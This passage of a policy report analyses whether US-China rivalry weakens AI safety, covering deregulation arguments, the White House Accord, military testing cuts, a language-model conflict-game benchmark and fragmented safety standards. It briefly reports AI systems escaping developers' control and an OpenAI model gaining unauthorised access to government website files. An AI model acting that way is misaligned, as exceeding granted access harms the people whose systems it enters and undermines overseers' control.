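*Mutually Assured Deregulation* challenges the officials' argument. Abiri asks whether a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules to win the AI race, a choice he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He leaves aside whether the race is real and whether cooperation would be better. He argues that the sacrifice makes a country more secure only if three assumptions are true.

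The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI abilities spread too quickly for this, citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Measured in time, however, the gap averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025. Each new ability American developers produce may spread to China within months, but they can stay ahead by continuing to produce new ones. Abiri's evidence is therefore stronger against a permanent advantage from one burst of speed than against a lasting lead.

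The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation considerably. Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation. It includes a review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is indirect evidence about AI, where a few months may matter more than in most industries.

By Sacks' figures, a 30-day review would use up between 11% and 17% of a lead of six to nine months, and a 90-day review between a third and a half. This assumes that the developer does nothing else during the review, but it could continue training its next model or finish its own tests. The delay also wouldn't grow with each release. If every American model came out a month later, the public lead would shrink by one month in total.

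The third assumption is that winning without safeguards makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes a country less safe. He expects deregulation to leave countries more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, later to biological weapons that more groups can make, and eventually to very powerful systems that nobody can control. These are arguments about what could happen, not measurements of what deregulation has done. The effects also depend on which rule is removed, since dropping a good test for biological dangers might cause them but dropping a useless form would not.

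ChinaTalk answers the officials differently, arguing that the United States might be able to delay releases and still keep its lead. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models, for example by training their own models on the American models' answers, which is called distillation. Leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that this should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation cuts it by about 6.5 months. If American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might hardly change.

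This reply applies only to delayed releases. ChinaTalk accepts that slowing development by limiting computing power or research would reduce the United States' lead. The estimate of 6.5 months also rests on little evidence and may soon be out of date. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences last, holding back a release would no longer slow Chinese developers much, but they would already be further behind. Either way, those who claim that a short safety review would hand China the lead have not given enough support for that claim.

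### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia and Meta) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord followed reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, and Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". On the same day, Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

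The accord is one page long. It calls for each company to set up its own controls and safety team, arrange independent audits or evaluations, and have a board committee check that problems are fixed, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then.

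These steps could increase testing, but the accord leaves the most important choices to the companies. It creates no enforceable federal requirement. Each company hires its own auditor, and the Associated Press notes that AI developers can limit what independent evaluators see and disregard what they find. Companies other than the six signatories have promised nothing under it. Microsoft, for example, did not sign, though it has submitted models to the government for testing.

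Auditors still have no standard method for checking how safely AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies such tests, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the booking is correct, so they can miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Competition with China didn't cause this gap in knowledge, which would remain if the competition ended.

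The accord may gain force over time. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to make the commitments binding. Gan's prediction that the accord won't slow the race seems reasonable for now, because nothing in it changes the reward for coming first.

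### Which claims the evidence supports

In the table, "shown" means that documents or public statements establish the claim, and "plausible" means that rivalry fits the facts but so does at least one other explanation.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US officials have used rivalry with China to argue against AI rules | Shown | Supporters of the 2025 moratorium and Trump both said so publicly |
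| Rivalry between states made a government or developer cancel a test | Unsupported | No document links a cancelled test to a foreign state |
| Rivalry shortened the US review from 90 days to 30 | Plausible | Trump cited China, but companies also feared product delays |
| Rivalry helped end the duty to report test results | Plausible | Trump also opposed Biden's rules for other reasons |
| Rivalry led the United States to restrict two of Anthropic's models | Plausible | The official reason was diversion, and MacCarthy links it to China |
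| Rivalry stopped the US testing centre from publishing results | Unsupported | Nobody has explained the decision publicly |
| Rivalry reduced testing in the EU or Britain | Unsupported | The EU duties had not begun, and Britain has no bill |
| Commercial competition shortened testing at OpenAI | Plausible | People familiar with the tests said so, but OpenAI cited automation |
| Rivalry between states shortened testing at OpenAI | Unsupported | The competitors in the report were companies |

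## Is there a military AI arms race, and does it make systems less safe?

The United States and China are both building AI into their armed forces, but public evidence doesn't show how far either is responding to the other. There is better evidence on testing, because since 2025 the Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently checks its weapons, partly to field them faster. The cuts affect all weapons, not only those with AI. Nobody has shown that competition with China caused the cuts or that a faulty system reached troops as a result.

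### Arms race or parallel investment?

In an arms race, each country spends more because the other does. Two countries can raise their spending on military AI at the same time without being in an arms race. For example, the technology might have become cheaper and more useful, so that each would spend more on it even if the other did not exist.

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the causes of war, described this with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two countries' yearly military spending, then from one year to the next

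change in x = ay − mx + g

change in y = bx − ny + h.

Here a and b measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending. The terms m and n measure how strongly the burden of its existing spending restrains each country, while g and h cover every other motive, such as old grievances or domestic lobbying. If mn is greater than ab, restraint outweighs reaction and spending settles at a stable level. If ab is greater and the other motives push spending up, spending grows without limit.

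Suppose two identical countries each spend $5 billion on military AI, with restraint of 0.4 and other motives worth $2 billion a year. The table shows each country's spending, in billions of dollars, for three strengths of reaction. In the second row, the first year's change is 0.2 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 + 2, or $1 billion.

| Reaction (a and b) | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
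| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Stays at 5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.4 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10.3 | 13.3 | Grows without limit |

Spending in an arms race can therefore stabilize, as it does in the second row, but at twice what the countries would have chosen without reacting to each other.

Two countries can end up with the same budgets with or without an arms race. If they ignore each other but a technical advance doubles their other motives from 2 to 4, both also end up spending $10 billion. A change that affects only one country is a more useful test. If the countries react with a strength of 0.2 and only one country's other motives double, its rival's spending still rises from $10 billion to about $13.3 billion. If the rival didn't react, its spending wouldn't change. Researchers could therefore look at what China does after Congress raises the American military AI budget for a purely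 domestic reason, such as jobs.

Richardson presented the equations as a description of what people would do if they did not stop to think, and he did not believe governments were bound to behave that way.

### What the budgets show

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, concluded in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race. Under the definition he used, from the political scientist Michael Wallace, two comparable countries must increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre thought the United States and China were probably comparable enough, but that military spending on AI was too low to qualify. One estimate put American military research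 on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

American spending has grown since then. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 31% a year, but from a very small base, and Wallace's threshold applies to the whole military budget. Growth in the whole budget may be approaching that threshold. The Pentagon has proposed $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), compared with just over $700 billion in 2020. If Congress agreed, growth over those seven years would average about 11% a year before inflation and noticeably less after it. Much of the money would pay for things other than AI, such as missile defence.

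China's announced defence budget grew by 7.2% each year from 2023 to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. The budget leaves out some military spending and gives no separate figure for AI. Transformer reported that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI sold AI to the military, so Wang had a commercial interest in a larger Pentagon budget.

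Even the American numbers are uncertain. The estimate of $5 billion for 2020 is about six times the request of $800 million for 2021, presumably because the two use different definitions of AI spending. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. Civilian companies also pay for most AI development, so an army that adopts a model anyone can download may become much more capable while its AI budget barely changes.

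American plans contain some evidence that the United States is responding to rivals. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that set up seven fast-moving projects. One of them, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulations so that American forces stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". The unclassified text repeatedly describes military AI as a race, but it never names China, and it attributes the race's momentum to innovation by American companies. This is at least as consistent with parallel investment in a new technology as with an arms race. A classified annex may be more specific.

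As Scharre records, some Chinese scholars expect a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and American writers have called much the same thing "hyperwar". In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster but worse. A planner who thinks this way could react to a rival's automation even if neither country's budget changed much. There is good evidence that American officials believe they are in a race, but little evidence that either country's AI spending follows the other's.

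### Is "race" the wrong word?

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object to the word "race" for several reasons, which they are developing in a forthcoming paper. They argue that competition in AI has no finish line, unlike the race to the Moon. The United States might gain an ability first, but the competition would continue, and only conquering or permanently disabling China would end it.

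This is a good objection to the idea that someone will "win" AI, but a weaker one to the term "arms race". Arms races don't usually have a finish line either, and Richardson's equations don't include one.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that knowledge spreads to rivals, so a country that speeds up its AI development may just speed up its rival's too. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, competitors knew that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If this is typical, American progress helps China advance whether or not Beijing feels threatened. But a short lead could still matter if a war began while it lasted.

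Armed forces may also find it harder to copy each other than companies do. Arbel and Tokson accept that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical know-how. Using AI well in combat may depend on similar things. In its strategy, for example, the Pentagon counts two decades of data from military operations as an advantage no other country can reproduce. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre described an "adoption competition", won by the military best able to change how it works. He estimated that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget, so he still saw no arms race in spending.

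The biggest disagreement is probably about AI that improves itself. If such a system kept pulling further ahead, building one first could be worth a great deal, and the word "race" would fit. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would keep pulling ahead because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They say China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has, so it might overcome the electricity shortage sooner than the United States. Nobody yet knows how large the returns from self-improvement would be.

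Calling the competition an arms race can also help to create one. If American leaders announce a race and spend accordingly, Chinese leaders may reasonably take this as a threat, which is how a security dilemma begins. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* argues that people who declare an arms race are usually pressing for more money, criticising those in office or calling for measures against the risks. Scharre worries that governments may make systems less safe by cutting testing because they believe they are in an arms race, even if they are wrong.

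### Has haste weakened military testing?

Haste has led to fatal mistakes in military programmes before. The V-22 Osprey is an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. GAO investigators found that the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect called a vortex ring state because of schedule pressure. Scharre recounts that the same effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case connects haste to harm at every step, but the programme's manager blamed the haste on a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

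Armed forces also have strong reasons to test carefully, since they want weapons that work in combat. But they tolerate more accidents than most employers would. Accidents accounted for nearly 32% of deaths among American service members between 2006 and 2020. The usual methods of testing weapons also don't work well on AI systems that learn from data. In 2019 RAND found that the Pentagon's methods were "nowhere close" to ensuring that AI would perform safely.

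In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian positions before the order, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The office oversaw 173 programmes in the 2025 financial year, down from 265 the year before. It removed some because testing was complete or the programme had ended, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

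These numbers work out to about three programmes per position before the cut, almost six just after it and about four in January 2026. The last figure overstates the recovery, because the office had dropped 92 programmes from its list. Staff told GAO that they had to cover types of weapon outside their expertise. They also lost access to some test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

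Programmes meant to field weapons quickly receive particularly little oversight. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the armed services would use this route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires.

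The cuts are good evidence that the United States reduced independent oversight of weapons testing, but it is less clear that rivalry between states was the cause. Hegseth's order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts as a way to improve efficiency and deploy the best systems quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year. A country has most reason to want weapons sooner if it has an adversary in mind, but Hegseth might have cut the office anyway, since he was shrinking the department's bureaucracy in general. In November 2025 he described the trade-off: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He thought that buying less cautiously would leave troops safer in battle. That could be true if a late weapon leads to more deaths than an unreliable one, but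 having fewer independent testers makes it harder to find out whether it does.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 makes a similar argument about AI. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people intend. He also listed test and evaluation in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". He probably meant that testing itself was an obstacle, because the sentence groups it with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A new board can waive requirements that are not set by law.

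The strategy also requires the department to make the newest commercial models available to its forces within 30 days of public release. This leaves little time to test a model for military uses that its developer may never have considered. Hegseth asked for measures of deployment speed, use and effect on missions, but none specifically for accidents or failures. His words are the clearest official statement that speed should take priority over some safety concerns, but they don't show which tests the department skipped.

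GAO questioned officials from 10 Pentagon AI projects about how they apply the department's principles for responsible AI, which include testing systems and monitoring them in use. Four said the requirements for their systems did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are across the department.

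The office responsible for the principles had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, and 29 of its 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) also reports that its coordinating council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. That lapse began before Hegseth took office, so neither he nor the 2026 strategy can have started it. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI. Poor organisation therefore explains at least some of the weakness, even if the emphasis on speed later made it worse.

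Militaries can develop weapons faster without testing them less. In a separate review, GAO recommended involving testers when a programme is first planned and testing repeatedly as it develops, partly on digital copies of the weapon. This could find faults earlier and save time, but people would still have to run and check the tests.

The strategy also led to a dispute with Anthropic because it requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. Without a supplier's limits, the military loses a safeguard that works even if its own tests miss something, though this is different from skipping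 a test. Competition with China might explain why the Pentagon wanted no limits on weapons, but it is a much weaker explanation for wanting none on domestic surveillance.

Most of the evidence of weakened testing concerns the United States, partly because its government lets auditors examine its testing. China's armed forces publish nothing comparable to GAO's audits. An American commission on AI and national security predicted in 2021 that China and Russia would probably test their military AI less rigorously than the United States, but this was a rival's forecast rather than a finding about Chinese tests.

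On 30 July 2026 the Pentagon's test office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed picture of American weaknesses. In this case officials did cite rivalry directly, but as a reason to restrict test results rather than to cut tests.

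### Who has signed military AI declarations

Governments have tried to agree on principles at a series of summits on responsible military AI. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both supported the call to action. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, while the United States and China declined. None of these documents is legally binding.

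Annett argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military* that American interest in faster decisions tends to make agreement with international norms a lower priority. This would fit an arms race, in which neither side wants limits that might slow it down. But the Trump administration also opposes international regulation of civilian AI, so it might have refused to sign even if China had agreed. A country that signs may also change little about its weapons.

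### Do arms races lead to war?

Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether arms races make war more likely. In 1979 Wallace compared 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came during an arms race (82%), but 3 of the other 71 (4%).

Paul Diehl challenged Wallace's result in 1983. Wallace had counted a large war such as the First World War as several separate disputes between pairs of countries, so a few wars strongly influenced his result. Diehl combined such cases and used a different measure of military build-ups. He found that war followed only a quarter of the disputes in which both sides had been building up their militaries, and that 10 of the 13 wars in his data came without a mutual build-up.

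A correlation also wouldn't show that arms races cause war, because countries that expect to fight have good reason to arm first. The political scientist Charles Glaser argues that a build-up can be sensible even if the rival responds, for example when new technology makes a country's existing weapons obsolete. In other cases, he thinks arms races waste money and make war more likely. The research therefore doesn't support a general rule that a military AI race would lead to war.

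AI could raise the danger in a way that these studies don't measure. Scharre compares automated warfare to financial markets, where computers trading in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded by halting trading automatically when prices move too fast. No authority could do the same for two armies whose systems were reacting to each other faster than their commanders could follow. This danger depends on how much control governments give to machines, and it could arise even if military budgets weren't growing unusually fast.

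Arbel and Tokson add that a government might attack if it believed its rival was about to gain a decisive weapon. They doubt that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, partly because many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks. But a frightened government might act on a mistaken belief.

### Language models in conflict games

Some researchers study escalation by giving language models the role of a government. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 scenarios, including military ones. In one, a defence minister chooses between limiting autonomous weapons and accelerating their development, while a rival makes the same choice. The scenario describes how good each of the four outcomes would be for both sides. Each scenario involves only one decision, so the test can't show how a crisis develops move by move.

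The models chose the option that was best for both players combined 61% of the time. In the 490 scenarios structured as a prisoner's dilemma, including the one about autonomous weapons, the average was 47%. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of these dilemmas, DeepSeek V3.2 in 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Cobben and colleagues report that changing the rules of the game improved results by up to 31%, and that adding a mediator helped most.

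These results are weak evidence about how states behave. All the models faced the same dilemmas, so the gap between 2% and 98% must come from how developers built and trained them. The scenarios also specify how much each outcome is worth, which real governments disagree about. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who "fails" this test has followed its own interest. A model answers at once, while a minister has to deal with generals, voters, allies and the consequences of earlier decisions. The scenarios are also artificial, since GPT-5.1 both wrote and filtered them, and human readers checked only 30.

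The results matter more for armed forces that ask such models for advice. The Pentagon's strategy includes a project to develop AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. A commander who switched to a newer model might get very different advice about the same crisis, and the strategy's 30-day target would leave little time to discover the difference.

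## Does rivalry between states split safety standards?

Rivalry between the United States and China keeps some of each country's models out of the other and limits the safety information they exchange. But their safety rules differ mostly because of domestic law and politics rather than rivalry. American rules also differ widely from those of the European Union, an ally.

Fragmentation is the division of safety standards, testing or information into national or bloc versions that other countries don't accept. Countries can differ in what the law requires developers to do, in the technical standards for how to do it, and in the methods and thresholds used to decide which test results count as dangerous.

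Countries that agree on one of these may still disagree on the others. Suppose two countries both require a trial in which novices attempt a laboratory task, and 5% succeed without an AI model and 10% with it. The model would be treated as dangerous by a country that acts whenever a model doubles the success rate, but not by one that acts only when the rate rises by at least 10 percentage points.

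Technical standards are probably the least divided. The United States, China and several European countries take part in the international committee behind ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. But a company can meet that standard and still build a dangerous model. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

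### One test in three jurisdictions

Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon shows how far the rules differ.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for severe risks. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it must assess several risks, including help with biological weapons. They define their own levels of acceptable risk, usually have to bring in outside evaluators, and report the results to the EU's AI Office, which can run its own evaluation.

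No federal law in the United States requires such a test. CAISI checks for biological dangers under voluntary agreements, and the executive order of June 2026 covers only models with strong cyber abilities. California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, but does not specify any assessment result that would block a release.

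China requires many public AI services to register with the internet regulator before launch. The national standard for these services calls for at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of at least 90%, but it mostly concerns content, such as political speech and discrimination. A separate Chinese policy framework warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons, but it is guidance and sets no threshold.

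Suppose a developer tests a model with its safeguards on, and the model gives dangerous biological advice in 2 of 1,000 attempts.

| Jurisdiction | Must the developer run this test? | Would the result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, if the model is among the most powerful | Possibly, if the developer or the AI Office finds the risk unacceptable |
| United States | Not under federal law | No, unless the government uses another power, such as export controls |
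| China | The registration standard has no specific test for it | Probably not, but the model could still fail on political content |

A developer could submit an American test report to the AI Office as evidence, but the office wouldn't have to agree with its conclusion. In China, the same report would not replace the content tests. European officials would learn very little about biological dangers from a Chinese registration, because the tests behind it measure something else.

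### What rivalry explains

Rivalry most clearly affects the restrictions that China and the United States place on each other's models. MacCarthy reports that China has not approved any American model, and that its authorities have told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing flaws that would allow American surveillance. The US Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from government systems. The restrictions may also be meant to protect domestic companies, as MacCarthy suggests by comparing them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

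A ban gives a developer less reason to meet the other country's standards, since passing a test would not give it access to the market. Testing can still happen under a ban. American and British officials could examine Moonshot's Kimi K3 together, and anyone can test a model that is available for download. If China requires its most capable models to be closed, as MacCarthy expects, foreign testers would need the developer's cooperation. Closing the models could reduce misuse but leave other governments knowing less about them.

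The Trump administration's request to keep new models from Britain's AISI shows that distrust of foreign testers can affect allies too. The administration wanted to review the models first "because they're American companies", as quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). It also wanted to check that they were secure before sharing them with partners, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The administration reversed its request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Voluntary testing agreements are evidently easy to interrupt, even between friendly governments.

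Secrecy also makes it harder for countries to accept each other's tests. The threshold in the American order of June 2026 is classified, so a foreign government can't copy it or judge whether it is strict enough. Some secrecy would remain even without rivalry, because published test questions about pathogens could help terrorists and would let developers train their models on the answers.

Governments could also use safety standards against foreign competitors. Xin Qiang, a scholar at Fudan University whom Chen quotes, warns against using AI governance to lock in technological advantages or hold back other countries. Two signs of such misuse are that a standard exempts domestic developers, or that a foreign model meets it and is still denied market access. MacCarthy proposes a system that could avoid both problems. A neutral body would set standards for cyber, biological and loss-of-control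 risks, and authorised auditors would test every model against them. American hosting sites could carry foreign open models only after the models passed. But if Washington banned Chinese models that had passed, certification would be of little use to their developers.

### Differences that would exist anyway

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 18 months before the United States imposed its broad controls on chip exports to China. The Act drew heavily on the EU's existing product safety law. China's content tests come from the Communist Party's control of public speech, which long predates competition over AI. In the United States, the lack of a federal testing law reflects divisions in Congress and the Trump administration's dislike of regulation.

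Comparing allies helps to show how much domestic politics matters. EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen told Reuters in October 2026 that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Trump rejects that kind of regulation even though Europe is not his main rival. Rivalry with China may widen the gap between the United States and Europe, since American officials cite China when they argue against stricter rules, but it can't be the only cause.

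### The network of safety institutes

The main attempt to develop common tests is a network of government institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

For their first joint test, American, British and Singaporean experts examined the academic knowledge of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, its tendency to make up answers and its performance in several languages. Later exercises compared safety tests in ten languages, then checked whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud and cyberattacks. These exercises can show why two testers get different results from the same model. They don't oblige any member to accept another's result, and their published topics did not include help with biological weapons.

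In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. In May 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, removed the word from the name of its AI consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that works on measuring AI. The consortium's goals now include promoting American AI systems.

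The new names are weak evidence that the institutes do less safety work. For example, NIST restarted the consortium's group on chemical and biological security at the same time as the name change. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, so it is also hard to compare the consortium's work before and after the change. The new goal could still make cooperation harder, since a foreign government may doubt a measurement standard from a body that also promotes American products.

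China is the most important country outside the network. Russia is also outside it, and Kenya was the only African founding member. Several Chinese institutions set up a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. China also takes part in the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN has a scientific panel of 40 researchers as well, which assesses evidence but does not test models itself. Finlay suggests linking the panel's work with that of the institutes.

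### Incidents and test results that states keep to themselves

Governments may withhold safety information even when sharing it would make everyone safer. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du point out in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that whoever discloses a failure suffers the consequences and may expose weaknesses to attackers.

Suppose a country loses 3 units by reporting an incident, and each of ten countries, including the one reporting, gains 1 unit from the report. The total gain is 10, but the reporting country would lose 3 to gain 1, so it stays silent. This happens even without rivalry. If the country also counts its main rival's gain as an equal loss to itself, the report is worth nothing to it even before subtracting the 3 units. Paying countries to report could solve the original problem, but rivals would need larger payments.

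Governments also can't share incidents they never hear about. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In the United States, Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's new AI task force, said in October 2026 that the task force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has since called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no details of how it would enforce this duty.

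AI incidents can easily cross borders. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. The following month, about 400 scientists called for an international registry of significant security incidents involving AI systems with strong cyber abilities. They wanted it to become public eventually. Such a registry would help countries outside the American and Chinese arrangements, but only if governments and developers were willing to contribute.

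### The US-China channel and dialogue

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI at their May 2026 summit in Beijing, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

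The White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would exchange, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the channel.

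In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts suggested different thresholds for reporting incidents. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese database without permission but did no damage, Washington would have to report it under the first threshold but not the second.

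The plans had become somewhat more ambitious by 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could make their evaluation methods more similar without changing either country's laws. But more than six weeks after the September announcement, he still described the incident channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

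Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the scope is unclear from his account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first referred to "any military decisions", but later only to launching a "major military operation". The second version might allow a drone to choose its own targets once a person had launched the operation.

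No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary did mention a much more general commitment to keep AI systems "under human control". Neither government had said when they would negotiate the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

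Rivalry continued alongside these talks. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Officials were preparing the AI dialogue as part of the countries' trade talks, so a trade dispute could disrupt it. Before the first round, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested discussing difficult subjects such as chip exports separately.

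According to CNA, the White House said on 3 December that companies in its voluntary accord would, by the end of the year, announce a process to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. This could help American officials learn about the kind of incident Triolo had in mind, but it doesn't require them to tell China.

### How to measure fragmentation

Researchers could measure fragmentation by counting shared requirements, mutually accepted tests and incidents that governments report to each other. In an invented example, jurisdiction A has 10 safety requirements, A's ally B has 8 and A's rival C has 5.

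| Pair | Requirements that either has | Requirements that both have | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| A and C | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| B and C | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The average overlap is 35%. A simple count like this gives a minor paperwork rule the same weight as a test for biological dangers, so researchers should report the overlap for severe risks separately.

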